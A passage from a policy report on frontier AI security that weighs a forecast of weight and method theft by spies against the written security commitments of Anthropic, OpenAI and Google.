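| 2025 | WSL2, because many staff can reach the weights | A bribe of $5,000 to an office cleaner might be enough to get something important |
| 2026 | WSL3, mainly by limiting fast connections out of data centers | About 2,000 people know important secrets; a $1 million operation would probably succeed |
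| Early 2027 | China steals the best American model, and the company moves to WSL4 | The company starts cutting access to about 200 people |
| Late 2027 | WSL5, with a great deal of government help | About 100 people have access |
| 2028 | | SSL5 |

Even in this scenario, then, methods stay exposed for longer than weights, because they are so much smaller and so many employees remember them. (Dean writes that stealing them takes around a million times less bandwidth, but by his own figures of one kilobyte and two terabytes it takes about two billion times less.)

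The forecast of spies is the weakest part. Dean assumes, based roughly on the Manhattan Project, that about 0.5% of the American company's key employees are passing information to the other side, rising to 1% in 2026. With 2,000 people, 1% would be 20 spies. At 0.5%, the chance of at least one spy is 63% among 200 people and 39% among 100. Halving the number of people with access therefore helps, but by less than Dean's story suggests, because in the story the last spy loses access at just the right time. There is also little reason to think that an AI company in San Francisco has the same proportion of spies as a wartime weapons program.

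The most important prediction, that the theft will happen in early 2027, cannot be checked yet. Some of the others have held up fairly well. *Closing the AI Security Gap* judges that the leading companies are now broadly at RAND's third level for weights, as Dean expected for 2026, though no outside audit has confirmed this.

He was less accurate about the effect of DeepSeek. He expected free models near the frontier to make security less of a priority through 2025, and thought companies would probably not change office and staff security much before 2027. But OpenAI reportedly sped up its security work after R1 and had divided sensitive projects into tents by summer 2025. The recorder in OpenAI's conference room suggests that these measures might not stop a well-funded spy from getting a third of a page.

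Some people who follow this debate conclude from such scenarios that a company needs WSL5 for its weights once AI makes AI research something like ten times faster. Soon afterwards, they think, it needs equally strong protection for its methods and against unauthorized use of its models on its own computers. The order makes sense because a stolen model that does research helps the thief right away, while a stolen method helps only after another training run. But when research moves that fast, the training run may not take long, so protecting methods can't be put off for years. Unauthorized internal use matters because a spy with a company login but no chips could run weapons research on the company's chips.

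Skeptics with experience in security doubt that anyone can protect a file in constant use from a determined state for two years, or that companies would accept the isolation required. Anthropic's experience partly supports these doubts. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes a February 2026 plan to simulate, at a small scale, how the company would work under extreme security, including on networks cut off from the outside. In May, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reported that early discussions had left the company skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

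By October Anthropic was somewhat more hopeful. It had built a prototype isolated environment, mainly to test how much isolation would reduce productivity, and planned to run some models in such environments in the near future. It hadn't focused on physical security to match. Timing is still a problem, because Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, while its target date for a broad set of security improvements is July 1, 2027.

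### What companies formally promise to protect

If R1 had shifted the industry's priorities from protecting weights to protecting methods, the change should appear in the companies' written safety policies. All three leading American developers have revised theirs since R1's release.

| Company and document | Protection for weights | Protection for training methods |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, July 2026 | Recommends roughly WSL4 across the industry for the most dangerous capabilities | No standard; gives them as a reason to redact reports |
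| Anthropic, *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, October 2026 | A goal of major hardening by July 2027 | Mentions "model training" in the same goal, without a level |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Encryption, monitoring and approval by several people | No standard |
| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework*, April 2026 | Levels based on RAND's 2024 scale, from "2+" to 4 | No standard |

Google's policy is the most specific. For models that could help with severe attacks using weapons of mass destruction, hacking or manipulation, it recommends level 2+, which is RAND's second level with extra protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. For a model that has made AI progress substantially faster than before, it recommends level 3. For one that could replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities at a similar cost, it recommends level 4. The stated aim in each case is to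 stop people from stealing or altering the weights.

Google also accepts, within limits, that free models can reduce the need for security. It may apply less security to a model that can't do anything meaningfully different from public models with weaker protection.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends roughly WSL4 once a model could stand in for the rare experts needed to make a new biological weapon, or could automate AI research. One trigger is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly caused by automated research. METR's judgment from October comes close to that, although it covers only well-specified tasks. If the leading companies are at WSL3, they may already be below the level Anthropic recommends, or may soon be.

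But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow it alone. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could be less safe if a careful company stopped while others went on. It had also narrowed an earlier commitment in May 2025, about a week before it introduced stronger protection for weights with Claude Opus 4. Previously, the only sophisticated insiders it had excluded from the threats the standard had to cover were those working for a state, but now it excluded all of them. Such insiders also endanger methods. So the formal promises about weights have become weaker in some ways since R1, and the companies didn't replace them with promises about methods.

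OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a separate entry for the weights of unreleased models, and another for limiting how staff and software can access them. The critical assets it names are model weights, training data and customer data. OpenAI wrote the document partly to comply with a European code of practice, which calls for developers to protect unreleased models, so the emphasis on these models may partly reflect regulators' priorities. OpenAI's older safety policy goes further in one respect. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that the policy requires extra safeguards during development for a model expected to reach the Critical level, whether or not OpenAI ever releases it.

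OpenAI acted on this with Astra. The company requires its strictest security for work involving the model, and in August many of those tasks were on hold until it could move them to better-protected systems. OpenAI was mainly worried about what the model might do, or what someone might do with it, and its announcement didn't mention the theft of training methods.

These policies can't show how much companies care about protecting their methods, because they deal with catastrophic harm, which a leaked training trick doesn't usually cause directly. A company also has strong commercial reasons to guard its secrets even if it never publicly promises to, and a published standard could help a thief. None of these documents mentioned OpenAI's tents. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that companies secure their riskiest internal models to at least WSL4, and suggests that they might later extend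 their lists of models to include training data and proprietary algorithms.

The clearest promise to restrict access to methods in the three companies' published safety plans came from Anthropic in October 2024, three months before DeepSeek released R1. In a non-binding security plan, included on the history page of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic proposed dividing its staff into several clearance levels and limiting who could see sensitive material, "including training techniques and hyperparameters" (the settings of a training run). Anthropic also proposed regular sweeps for listening devices, decoy files of fake weights, and approval by more than one person before anyone could reach the real weights.
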